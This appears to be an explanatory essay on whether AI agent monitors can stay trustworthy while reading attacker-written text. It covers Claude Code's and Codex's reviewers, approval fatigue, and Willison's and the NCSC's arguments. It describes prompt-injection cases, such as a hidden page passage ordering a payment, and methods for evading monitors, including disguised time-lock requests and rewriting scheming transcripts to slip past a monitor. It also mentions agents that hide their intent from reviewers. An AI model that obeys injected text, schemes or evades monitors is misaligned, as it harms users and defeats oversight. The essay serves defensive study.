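# Can an AI monitor stay trustworthy when it must read text an attacker wrote?

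## What an agent monitor reads and who writes it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by working in a loop with tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or an email account. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes this loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call. If it calls a tool, the tool's output becomes part of the conversation. After a few dozen steps, the conversation contains text by many authors, most of whom the user has never met.

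An agent monitor is a separate model or program that inspects an agent's inputs, actions or record of work and approves, blocks or flags them. Developers increasingly use monitors in place of people, who used to approve the agent's riskier actions one at a time. But a monitor has to read to judge, and much of the useful material comes from outside sources, such as web pages, emails and files from strangers. Security researchers treat any such text as attacker-controlled content if someone hostile could have written or altered it, even if no one has.

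### Why people stopped approving each action

As a safeguard, coding agents at first asked the user for permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked before every file change and shell command. Users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* concedes, and they got into the habit of approving. They accepted 93% of the prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

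A high approval rate by itself is weak evidence of fatigue, since most requests are harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer for its Codex agent approves about 99% of requests, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). An experiment that Anthropic commissioned provides better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's monitor blocked 89% of the same commands.

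The testers had no project at stake, which may have made them more careless than an engineer would be near a production database. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. These caveats less easily explain the decline within a session, which also fits the results of *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people who review code written by agents. As their approvals rose, they wrote 28% fewer comments. The reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved trust. *Habituation at the Gate* cannot rule this out, but argues that the drop in effort is too large for that explanation alone. Willison (2026), in his note on *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, doubts some of Anthropic's other security results but accepts that confirmation fatigue is real. People do object when the decision is big enough. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents to them,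 compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

Many users also bypassed the permission prompts. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which covers nearly anything a program can do. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. For these users, the realistic alternative to a monitor was no check at all. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues consider permissions indispensable but find the conventional ways of granting them inadequate for software that acts on its own.

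### One request, followed through the system

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page of product reviews. The agent calls its browser tool, which returns the page's text as a tool result. Someone has hidden a passage in the page directing the agent to pay the page's author and falsely stating that the user has authorised the payment. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a similar case in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* to illustrate prompt injection, which is text placed in content so that a language model treats it as an instruction instead of as material to process.

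If the injection works, the agent writes a line of explanation and proposes a command that sends the money. The software holds the command and passes it to a monitor, along with whatever else the designers included. If the monitor approves the command, it runs. If the monitor blocks it, the agent usually receives a refusal and looks for another way to finish the job.

An agent monitor judges an action before it runs. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing multi-agent systems, includes a monitor that receives only the current action, gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and blocks it at 0.5 or above. Other designs give the monitor the whole conversation.

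A monitor can also screen text before the agent reads it. Claude Code, for example, has a probe that scans tool results. When a passage looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning but still lets the agent read the result. This kind of monitor has to read hostile text in order to detect it.

A monitor can also review the record afterwards. Anthropic had a model re-grade finished sessions that its safety systems had flagged, scoring how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Zhang and colleagues want every deployed system to keep logs detailed enough for such reviews. A reviewer of finished sessions has time and can see the outcome, but it cannot undo harm such as lost money. There can be very little time to stop an injection. In the simulated transcripts that Pramod and colleagues assembled, the stretch from the agent's first commitment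 to something harmful to the completion of the harmful goal had a median length of two messages. The median was ten for "decomposition" attacks, in which the user splits a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces.

Not every monitor is a language model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes monitors as fixed rules with a memory. Such a rule might, for example, withdraw a tool once the agent has read something untrusted, so the agent would lose its payment tool as soon as it read the review page. The rule depends only on whether the agent has read an untrusted page, so no wording on the page can prevent the withdrawal. The rule would also block a payment that the user wanted.

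### Who can write each text

The designers of the monitor in the payment case could show it any of these:

| Text | Who writes it | How hostile text can get in |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's own instructions | The developer, sometimes the customer | Hardly at all, short of a break-in |
| The user's request | The user | The user pastes in something from elsewhere, or is the attacker |
| Standing instructions stored with a project | Anyone who can edit the project | The user copies a stranger's project |
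| The agent's explanation | The agent | The agent repeats claims from the page |
| The proposed command | The agent | The page dictates the command, or a part such as the payee |
| The tool result | Whoever wrote the page or email | Directly |
| File contents | Colleagues, strangers, or the agent | Directly, or the agent saves hostile text to disk |
| Provenance: the system's own record of where content came from | The surrounding software | Through details the attacker picks, such as a web address |

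The row for the command is easy to overlook. A monitor that reads only the request and the command never sees the page, but text on the page may have led the agent to propose the command. The attacker can therefore still influence what the monitor reads, but only through the agent. The monitor can still see that a command pays an unknown account, whatever led the agent to propose it.

Labels can also mislead. Agents often delegate parts of a task to other agents, and a subagent sees the first agent's instruction where the user's message would normally be. Anthropic points out that this makes every delegated task look fully authorised. Its monitor therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while it is still clear that the agent chose it.

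Developers disagree about what a monitor should read. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the monitor in its auto mode reads the user's messages, most tool calls and the project's standing instructions, but no tool results. The reviewer in OpenAI's *Auto-review* also reads relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible updates, but not the agent's hidden reasoning.

### Obeying, believing and failing to take in

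If the monitor does read the review page, the hidden passage can spoil its verdict in several ways. The verbs used for these describe effects on the monitor's output, not its internal workings.

The monitor may *obey* an instruction in the passage that says any system checking the agent should approve its actions. This is prompt injection again, with the monitor as the target.

The monitor may instead accept the passage as true, in which case the attacker does not need to include an instruction. If the page falsely states that the user agreed to the payment last week, the monitor can apply its policy correctly and still let the payment through. Training a model to ignore commands in web pages does not obviously help, because the page contains no command. The false claim can also come from the agent. It might write that the user had implicitly approved something, and the monitor might accept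 this, so Anthropic removes the agent's prose from its monitor's view. A monitor can also misjudge consent when nobody is lying. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its monitor had let through and found that in most of them, the monitor had identified the danger but mistaken something in the session for permission. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the monitor took this as permission to overwrite the change's history.

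The monitor may also *fail to take in* what matters. Zhang and colleagues describe content so long that a model no longer attends effectively to the system's instructions, and invisible characters that break up words a filter would otherwise catch. The same failure can happen without an attacker. If a user tells Claude Code not to publish anything yet, the monitor finds that limit by re-reading the transcript at each check. The message may disappear when the software condenses a long transcript to save space. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a fixed rule instead.

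### Evasion, poisoning and what "trustworthy" could mean

These failures all happen after the monitor has been trained. Changing a harmful input so that a trained detector passes it is called *evasion*. *Poisoning* means corrupting the data a detector learns from, so that its later verdicts are wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes the two by timing: poisoning happens during training, evasion after deployment. The taxonomy lists prompt injection separately, but an injection that gets a payment past a trained monitor is evasion by the definition above. The same web page could also poison the monitor if the developer later collects approved sessions as examples of harmless behaviour and retrains the monitor on them, because the fraudulent payment would be among those examples.

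The strictest standard for a monitor is that no text ever fools it. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning methods lack security proofs like those behind much of modern cryptography, and that developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect firm guarantees from systems like theirs either. A fixed rule that withdraws the payment tool can meet this standard, but only for payments.

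A looser standard is that text rarely fools the monitor. Researchers can measure this, but the result holds only for the inputs they test. An adaptive attacker, who knows or probes the defence and changes the attack in response, searches for inputs the monitor misses. An attacker who doesn't adapt can still succeed by trying repeatedly. If a monitor misses 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

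A monitor might be good enough if fooling it takes more attempts, skill and risk of exposure than the potential gain justifies for attackers. On this view, the arrangements around the monitor matter as much as its accuracy. For example, Claude Code normally goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, which limits how many times a hijacked agent can try to get past the monitor.

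### Why not make the monitor stricter

A detector's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it blocks or flags. Suppose agents perform 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and the monitor has a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. It catches 8 of the harmful actions and misses 2. It also blocks or flags about 50 of the 9,990 harmless actions, so only 8 of its roughly 58 alarms are real, or about one in seven. Most of the alarms are false because harmful actions are so rare, even though the monitor is right about 99.5% of the harmless ones.

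Making a monitor stricter usually means lowering the suspicion score at which it blocks, or instructing it to lean towards blocking. Anthropic has published figures for both a strict and a more lenient setting. Its monitor begins with a quick filter that errs on the side of blocking, and this filter alone stops 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of harmful ones. A slower stage then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. With both stages running, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.4% and the miss rate rises to 17%. Applied to the same invented 10,000 actions, the strict setting gives about 850 false alarms and the lenient one about 40, while the expected number of missed harmful actions goes from 0.7 to 1.7. Catching one more harmful action costs some 800 extra interruptions. (The miss rates are rough. They rest on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, not on attacks.)

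Eight hundred interruptions would bring back the clicking that monitors were meant to end. OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in its automated code reviewer because it concluded that people bypass slow or noisy checks. Pramod and colleagues account for false alarms in their scoring by allowing each monitor to flag 10% of harmless transcripts and comparing how many harmful ones each catches.

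Lowering the threshold at which the monitor blocks suspicious actions does not solve the problem of hostile text, because the text changes how suspicious an action looks. If the hidden passage makes the payment look as routine as saving the summary to a file, any threshold low enough to block the payment will also block saving the summary.

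## The case that no monitor reading hostile text can be trusted

If a passage on a web page can make a fraudulent payment look routine, perhaps nobody should rely on a monitor that reads such passages. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, has long held roughly this view. Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection explained, with video, slides, and a transcript*, considered two ways of guarding a language model with more AI: checking text before the model reads it, and checking the model's output for signs that someone has subverted it. He found both tempting and expected both to fail. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an explanation of the weakness he had in mind. The full argument goes like this:

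1. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them.
2. The monitor is a language model.
3. So the text that the monitor inspects can act on the monitor.
4. Attackers keep changing their text, while the monitor stays the same until its developer updates it.
5. Text that has already misled the agent may mislead a similar monitor too.

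### One stream of text

The NCSC's explanation starts from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A careless website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a hostile visitor can type something that the database runs as a command. Developers can prevent this with a "parameterised query", which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database engine never treats the text as a command.

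Language models have no equivalent, according to the centre's technical director for platforms research, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens before it, whoever wrote them. Developers can mark a stranger's text as data, train the model to prioritise its real instructions, or scan for attacks. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

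One of the NCSC's examples closely resembles a monitor. A recruiter asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job, and the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. Like a monitor, the model must approve or reject a document written by someone with an interest in the verdict. A model asked to judge rather than act still receives instructions and data through the same channel.

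Security engineers call a privileged program a "confused deputy" if someone with fewer privileges can trick it into using its powers on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and says their developers can only reduce the risk and limit the damage. A monitor has the power to give approval, so on this view an attacker could trick it into approving something it should reject.

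Some experimental evidence supports the claim that this boundary is missing. In June 2026 Willison discussed *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Developers wrap text in tags that tell the model whether it comes from the system, the user or the model's own reasoning. The researchers found that models relied more on a text's style than on its tags. Rewriting attacks to keep their meaning but no longer sound like a model's reasoning cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%. These attacks aimed to extract forbidden answers, not to fool a monitor. The result supports both sides, because attackers can easily imitate a style, but a light rewrite of the incoming text stopped most of the attacks.

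Language models are not the only systems that lack an enforced boundary between data and instructions. Cohen observed in *Computer Viruses* (1987) that computers in general have no fundamental distinction between data and program, because information gets its meaning from whatever interprets it. Database engineers restored the distinction by specifying how the engine interprets its input. A language model's interpretation comes from training, and nobody can specify it by hand. Without an enforced boundary, there is no guarantee that the model will interpret hostile text correctly, but this doesn't tell us how often it will fail. A clerk reads forged and genuine letters the same way and still catches many of the forgeries.

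### Why 99% is a failing grade

Willison argues that a defence without a guarantee can't be trusted, because a motivated attacker will keep trying until an attack gets through, even if a filter stops 99% of them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he also gives a failing grade to commercial "guardrail" products that advertise stopping 95% of attacks. He argued in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025) that if defences against SQL injection had failed 1% of the time, thieves would have emptied everyone's bank accounts decades ago.

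*The Economist* suggested in September 2025 that AI developers should think like Victorian engineers, who built in extra strength because they could not trust their iron. Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, agreed that software built on language models resembles physical engineering in this way, but rejected the approach for security because attackers look for weaknesses, whereas bad iron fails at random.

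Willison also objects to the randomness of language models. In March 2026, when Anthropic introduced the monitor in Claude Code, he wrote that he remained unconvinced by AI-based protections because they are "non-deterministic by nature". This objection is weaker, because a monitor that always gave the same verdict on the same text could still be wrong, and an attacker who found the error could reuse it. Security can also depend on probability. Someone could guess an encryption key by luck, but cryptographers can calculate how unlikely that is. Nobody can calculate the equivalent probability for a monitor when an attacker chooses the inputs.

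Willison has since become less pessimistic about how easily attacks succeed. In June 2026 he reported on a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attempt by someone like these volunteers probably had less than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of working. Willison said the result matched his impression that training by the AI companies had made injection much harder. He still advised against any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

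In August 2026 Willison preferred Claude Code's monitor to human approval, but he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's results against prompt injection. He also doubted that any version of the monitor could catch a malicious software package if the agent was following a project's own instructions to run it. Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack in which a hostile download led Claude Code to run the attacker's program, and he said it worked 80% of the time. In a few runs the agent noticed the program and tried to stop it, but the monitor blocked the agent from doing so.

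Rehberger's attack counts against the monitor, but it doesn't support the argument that models can't reliably separate instructions from data. Willison acknowledged, after a reader objected, that no model had obeyed an instruction from the attacker's website. The agent and the monitor had both misjudged what was in the agent's environment, so the attack would have worked even if both could separate instructions from data perfectly.

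Willison and Rehberger both conclude that unattended agents belong in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and networks a program can reach. David C likewise prioritizes fixed limits on the system's actions over attempts to keep hostile text away from the model. The NCSC still recommends monitoring. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a developer who logs failed tool calls may notice an attack early. But the NCSC warns against a system that is safe only if detection never fails.

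### Text that fools both models

A monitor helps most when it fails in different cases from the agent. Suppose hostile pages hijack an agent in 1 case out of 100, and the monitor misses 1 harmful action in 100 when tested alone. If these failures are independent, an attack gets past both models in 1 case out of 10,000. If every page that hijacks the agent also fools the monitor, attacks succeed in 1 case out of 100, the same rate as with no monitor.

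The monitor and the agent may fail on the same attacks, because developers often build both from the same family of models. Claude Code's monitor first ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 regardless of which model the agent used, so if the agent also ran on Sonnet 4.6, the model was checking itself. Cohen similarly argued that if everyone used identical defences against computer viruses, a single "ultimate virus" might defeat them all, so defenders should prefer a variety of defences, even incompatible ones.

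But Cohen was reasoning about many users' computers and offered no measurements. Willison and David C don't measure how often an agent and its monitor fail together either, so this is the least supported step in the argument. The two models also have different jobs. A page that persuades an agent to send money may have no effect on a monitor that only checks whether the user asked for a payment, especially if the monitor never sees the page. How often they fail together depends on which models a developer pairs and what each one reads.

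### The reference monitor of 1972

Computer security researchers defined a trustworthy monitor long before language models existed. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though some could write programs and might be hostile. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported a panel's proposal for a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a table of permissions. The table might have a row for each user and a column for each file, with entries such as "read" or "write".

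Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

A language-model monitor fails the size requirement. Anderson rejected one operating system of the time partly because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. Language models commonly have billions of parameters, and nobody can work out from them what verdict the model will give on every possible text.

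Whether the monitor fails the requirement to be tamper-proof is more debatable. An attacker who writes a misleading web page doesn't change the monitor's code or parameters, so a defender could call the result a wrong answer rather than tampering. But in Anderson's design, a file's contents don't affect who may open it. When a language model reads the file before deciding, the contents help determine the decision, so an attacker who wrote them can get the benefit of tampering without breaking in.

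A language-model monitor can meet the remaining requirement, because ordinary software decides when to call it. Users often undermine this by exempting programs from the checks. Anderson pointed out that any exempt program becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. By that rule, the OpenAI users who had pre-approved every command beginning with "python" had made any program they might run in Python part of their security apparatus.

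Anderson also doubted the value of hiring attackers to test security. They can find flaws, and no such team was known to have failed by 1972, but if they do fail, the system's security is still unknown. Likewise, the security of Irarrázaval's assistant is still unknown after the 6,000 emails.

Still, a reference monitor has an easier task. If a user has given an agent a payment tool, the table permits the payment whether the idea came from the user or from a web page. Developers turn to language models because no table records what the user meant. Anderson's requirements are a good reason not to make a language model the only protection for something valuable, but they aren't a reason to leave it out when the alternative is a table that permits the theft.

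### Cohen's proof about viruses

The critics of monitors can also appeal to mathematics. By Cohen's definition, a virus is a program that infects others, which means that it inserts a copy of itself, possibly an altered one, into them. He then proved that no program can correctly sort all programs into viruses and non-viruses. The proof, which he had already set out in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), works by contradiction:

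1. Suppose that someone has a perfect detector. Given any program, it always answers, and the answer is always right.
2. Then someone else can write a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of what the detector predicts.
3. If the detector answers "virus", the program infects nothing. So it isn't a virus, and the detector was wrong.
4. If the detector answers "not a virus", the program infects other programs. So it is a virus, and the detector was wrong again.
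5. Either way the perfect detector has made a mistake, so it can't exist.

Watching what programs do, instead of reading their code, has the same problem. Cohen's example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable programs. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus. Whether it does so depends on the code someone gives it, so predicting its behaviour means judging that code by its appearance, a problem he had already proved unsolvable.

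The proof still allows for a detector that makes mistakes. A cautious one could flag every program that tries to consult it. It would wrongly flag Cohen's program, which infects nothing once flagged, but that false alarm would be harmless. Cohen noted that any particular virus can be caught by some detection scheme, though some virus can evade any particular scheme. He suggested tolerating false alarms and some misses to catch many viruses. An attacker who knew the detector's threshold could stay below it, but the virus might then have to spread slowly. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, likewise argues that impossible in theory "doesn't mean hopeless" and that defenders should look for what works well in practice.

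For an agent monitor, Cohen's proof matters most when a command runs a program. No monitor can decide correctly, for every program, whether running it will do harm, although it can block programs it doesn't understand. This limit is logical and holds even when no text misleads the monitor, so a hand-written virus scanner has it too. The proof therefore gives no reason to trust a language model less than any other detector.

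### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A newer result does depend on what a language model can work out. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study a filter placed in front of a powerful, untrusted model. The filter should pass innocent prompts and reject those that would make the model produce something harmful. They prove that for some models, no filter can do this if it runs much faster than the model.

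They rely on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In the best-known version, the solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *n*. The answer is *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*. The puzzle's creator made *n* by multiplying two secret primes, and can use them to find the answer with far fewer squarings. Cryptographers believe everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and that extra computers don't help.

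In the construction, an attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the key is the solution to such a puzzle, and makes the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random bits to choose among possible next words. The attacker gives it the disguised bits instead, and it produces an ordinary-looking prompt. The model recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without time to do the squarings cannot tell this prompt from an innocent one.

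The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide the bits, and that the filter is much faster than the model. It also assumes that the model looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds, which Ball and colleagues concede may be contrived. They reply that weaknesses that seemed artificial have proved real before, as when thieves stole more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. Two further theorems cover slower filters, as long as they run in polynomial time (roughly, too little time to break encryption), but assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key.

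The theorem applies most directly to a filter that reads a web page before the agent does. But a monitor that checks the agent's proposed command acts after the agent has decoded any hidden request, so it can see a command to pay a stranger however well the page disguised the request.

Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about filters that check a model's output, and it holds even when the filter has more computing time than the model. But in their construction, the harm depends on the solution to a puzzle that no efficient filter can solve, and few payments are like that. The closer practical cases are outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers.

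Ball and colleagues argue that if a developer tried to avoid the main theorem by making the filter as capable as the model, someone would have to align the filter, and there would be little reason to keep the untrusted model. The second point is weaker for agents, because the developer may trust the agent's model well enough and worry only about what it reads. A second copy that reads less could then be worth having. But an equally strong monitor from the same family may share the agent's weaknesses and be fooled by the same text, while a weaker one may miss what the agent understood.

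Cohen's proof and the filtering theorems rule out perfect detection, but neither sets a miss rate. Both are consistent with a monitor that misses half of all attacks or only one in a million. Willison's conclusion therefore rests on his claim that attackers will keep trying until one gets through, and how long that takes depends on the miss rate. A hundred independent attempts will probably beat a monitor that misses 1% of attacks, but if it misses one in a million, an attacker needs about 693,000 for an even chance. Some thieves might make that many attempts to get into a bank, but few would do so to steal $50.

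## The case that a monitor can be kept good enough

Companies that deploy monitors mostly accept that some attacks will get through, and ask whether a monitor is still worth having. Anthropic wrote that its monitor for Claude Code "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable". Willison reported that Anthropic's Cat Wu said the risks from prompt injection and data theft were "far lower than the average human reviewer".

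On this view, a monitor has to work better than whatever would realistically check the agent in its place, and its developer has to fix weaknesses faster than attackers find and exploit new ones. Researchers can test the first condition by having people and monitors review the same dangerous actions. The second is much harder to measure because it depends on how fast both developers and attackers work.

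### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit those in a designated folder and run local commands. Until April 2026, users could either approve its steps outside the sandbox themselves or switch to "Full Access", which removes the limits. OpenAI then added another option, Auto-review, which Trębacz and colleagues describe. When the agent asks to do something outside the sandbox, a second Codex agent decides whether to allow it, in place of the user.

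OpenAI lists the requests that trigger a review: commands that need wider permissions, network connections that the sandbox blocks, edits outside the allowed folders, calls to certain connected tools, and browser visits to new sites. Anything the sandbox already permits runs without review.

The reviewer's decision depends on what the user intended, the environment, the security policy and the action's likely impact. It can therefore approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. OpenAI wants it to refuse a risky action that comes from instructions in untrusted content and conflicts with the user's instructions. At launch it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, though Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risks and intentions.

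When the reviewer denies an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result another way. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can override a denial to allow one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. These figures are good evidence that Auto-review is convenient, but they are little help in judging its safety, because they don't show how many of the 713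 approved actions it should have denied.

Dangerous actions are too rare in OpenAI's own traffic to fill a test set, so the safety tests relied on synthetic cases. They measured recall, the share of harmful cases that the monitor catches:

| Test | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager agent: unintended data transfers, weakened security, irreversible operations | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Prompt injection: remote code execution, theft of secrets, uploads to outsiders | 99.3% | 0.7% |
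| Prompt injection, with destructive deletions and data tampering included | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% | 3.9% |

The 90.2% for prompt injection appears only in a footnote. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer let most of the additional cases through because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. That may be right, but the miss rate for prompt injection still varies fourteenfold depending on which attacks count. The MonitoringBench figure is also generous, because a session counts as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, even if that action wasn't the harmful one.

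OpenAI's human and automated testers also misled the reviewer into approving commands that no user had approved. Trębacz and colleagues report this themselves and warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. They add that it isn't a defence against an agent that strategically hides its intent, which could make a harmless-looking request or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't see its actions.

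Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, later commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each, on the versions of Codex and Claude Code available in July 2026. Attacks on Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with Full Access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so Auto-review and the sandbox together prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This is well below the earlier figure of 99.3%, but some of the successful attacks may never have triggered a review, so the reviewer may not have misjudged all of them. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. The attacks might have succeeded more often if Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Codex instead of an older Claude model.

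None of the attacks succeeded against Claude Code with its monitor on. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without one, so there were almost no successful attacks for the monitor to stop.

### Better than which reviewer?

The main evidence that a monitor can beat people is an Anthropic experiment in which paid testers refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, while the monitor blocked 89%. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. The research vendor changed only the text of the prompt, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

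The monitor blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. It allowed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers blocked 6 of those, so 110 got past both. If the testers had reviewed only those 116, and had done no better than they did in the experiment, they would have raised the overall catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People who see a prompt only occasionally might pay more attention, but the experiment didn't test that.

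The flagged sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic had a model re-grade also favor the monitor. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the monitor. Here "serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing different work.

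Anthropic says that switching to the monitor is "arguably a regression" for users who carefully review every action rather than approve by habit, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure. But careful reviewers may be getting rarer. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands skip approval, and Anthropic found that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

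These rules can also defeat a monitor. While its monitor is on, Claude Code suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run. OpenAI leaves more to the user. It recommends narrow rules and warns that broad ones often remove the boundary Auto-review is supposed to guard.

This evidence makes a good case for replacing habitual clicking with a monitor when the danger comes from the agent's own mistakes. It doesn't show what happens when someone tries to fool the monitor, because the planted commands were plainly dangerous and nobody had written them to look harmless to a language model. Cohen's worry about identical defences also applies, since everyone who uses the same monitor shares its blind spots, while human reviewers differ from one another. So a monitor could make fewer mistakes than people do on ordinary commands and still be easier to exploit at scale.

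### Retraining against an automated attacker

Developers respond to this by looking for the blind spots first. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for the agent in its Atlas web browser:

1. A language model proposes a hostile text. OpenAI has trained this attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards it when an attack succeeds.
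2. A simulator shows the attacker how the browser agent would respond, including the agent's reasoning.
3. The attacker revises the text and tries again, several times if necessary.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent, giving priority to attacks that the current version fails to resist. It also uses the records to improve the monitoring and other safeguards around the agent.

One attack in a test inbox led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked it to draft an out-of-office reply. OpenAI retrained the agent on attacks found this way and released the new version to all Atlas users.

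OpenAI expects to stay ahead because its own attacker has access to reasoning that outsiders can't see, and because it can use more computing power to search for attacks. But it considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and aims to keep making attacks harder.

The 2025 account gives no success rates, but OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes a stronger automated attacker, does. OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a varied group of defending models. It rewarded the attacker for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them while still completing the original task, so a defender couldn't win by refusing to do anything. In scenarios outside its training, GPT-Red found a working attack on the older GPT-5.1 model in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on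 0.05% of what OpenAI calls GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, and OpenAI found no loss of general ability.

These figures are for agents, and the gains might not carry over to a monitor, which has a different job. The best evidence from a monitor already in use comes from a two-week pilot that Anthropic ran with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some that the monitor missed. Anthropic strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The monitor caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

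Merkelbach and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Adversarial Training Makes Scheming Monitors Harder to Evade*, retrained the monitor itself. Their monitor reads the record of an agent's session, including its tool calls, and scores it for "scheming" from 0 (harmless) to 10. Scheming roughly means that the agent is secretly working against the people it is meant to serve. They trained an attacker model to rewrite records the monitor had flagged so that the scheming remained but was harder to see. Then they trained the monitor to detect the concealed cases it had missed.

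To measure the gain, they took records that both the original and the retrained monitor had flagged correctly, asked six language models to rewrite them, and counted how often each monitor passed a rewritten record as harmless. The retrained monitor was substantially harder to fool. None of the six models was the attacker used in training, although that attacker was built from one of them, Qwen3-235B. The gains also extended to new subject areas, and the monitor became modestly better at detecting scheming in general.

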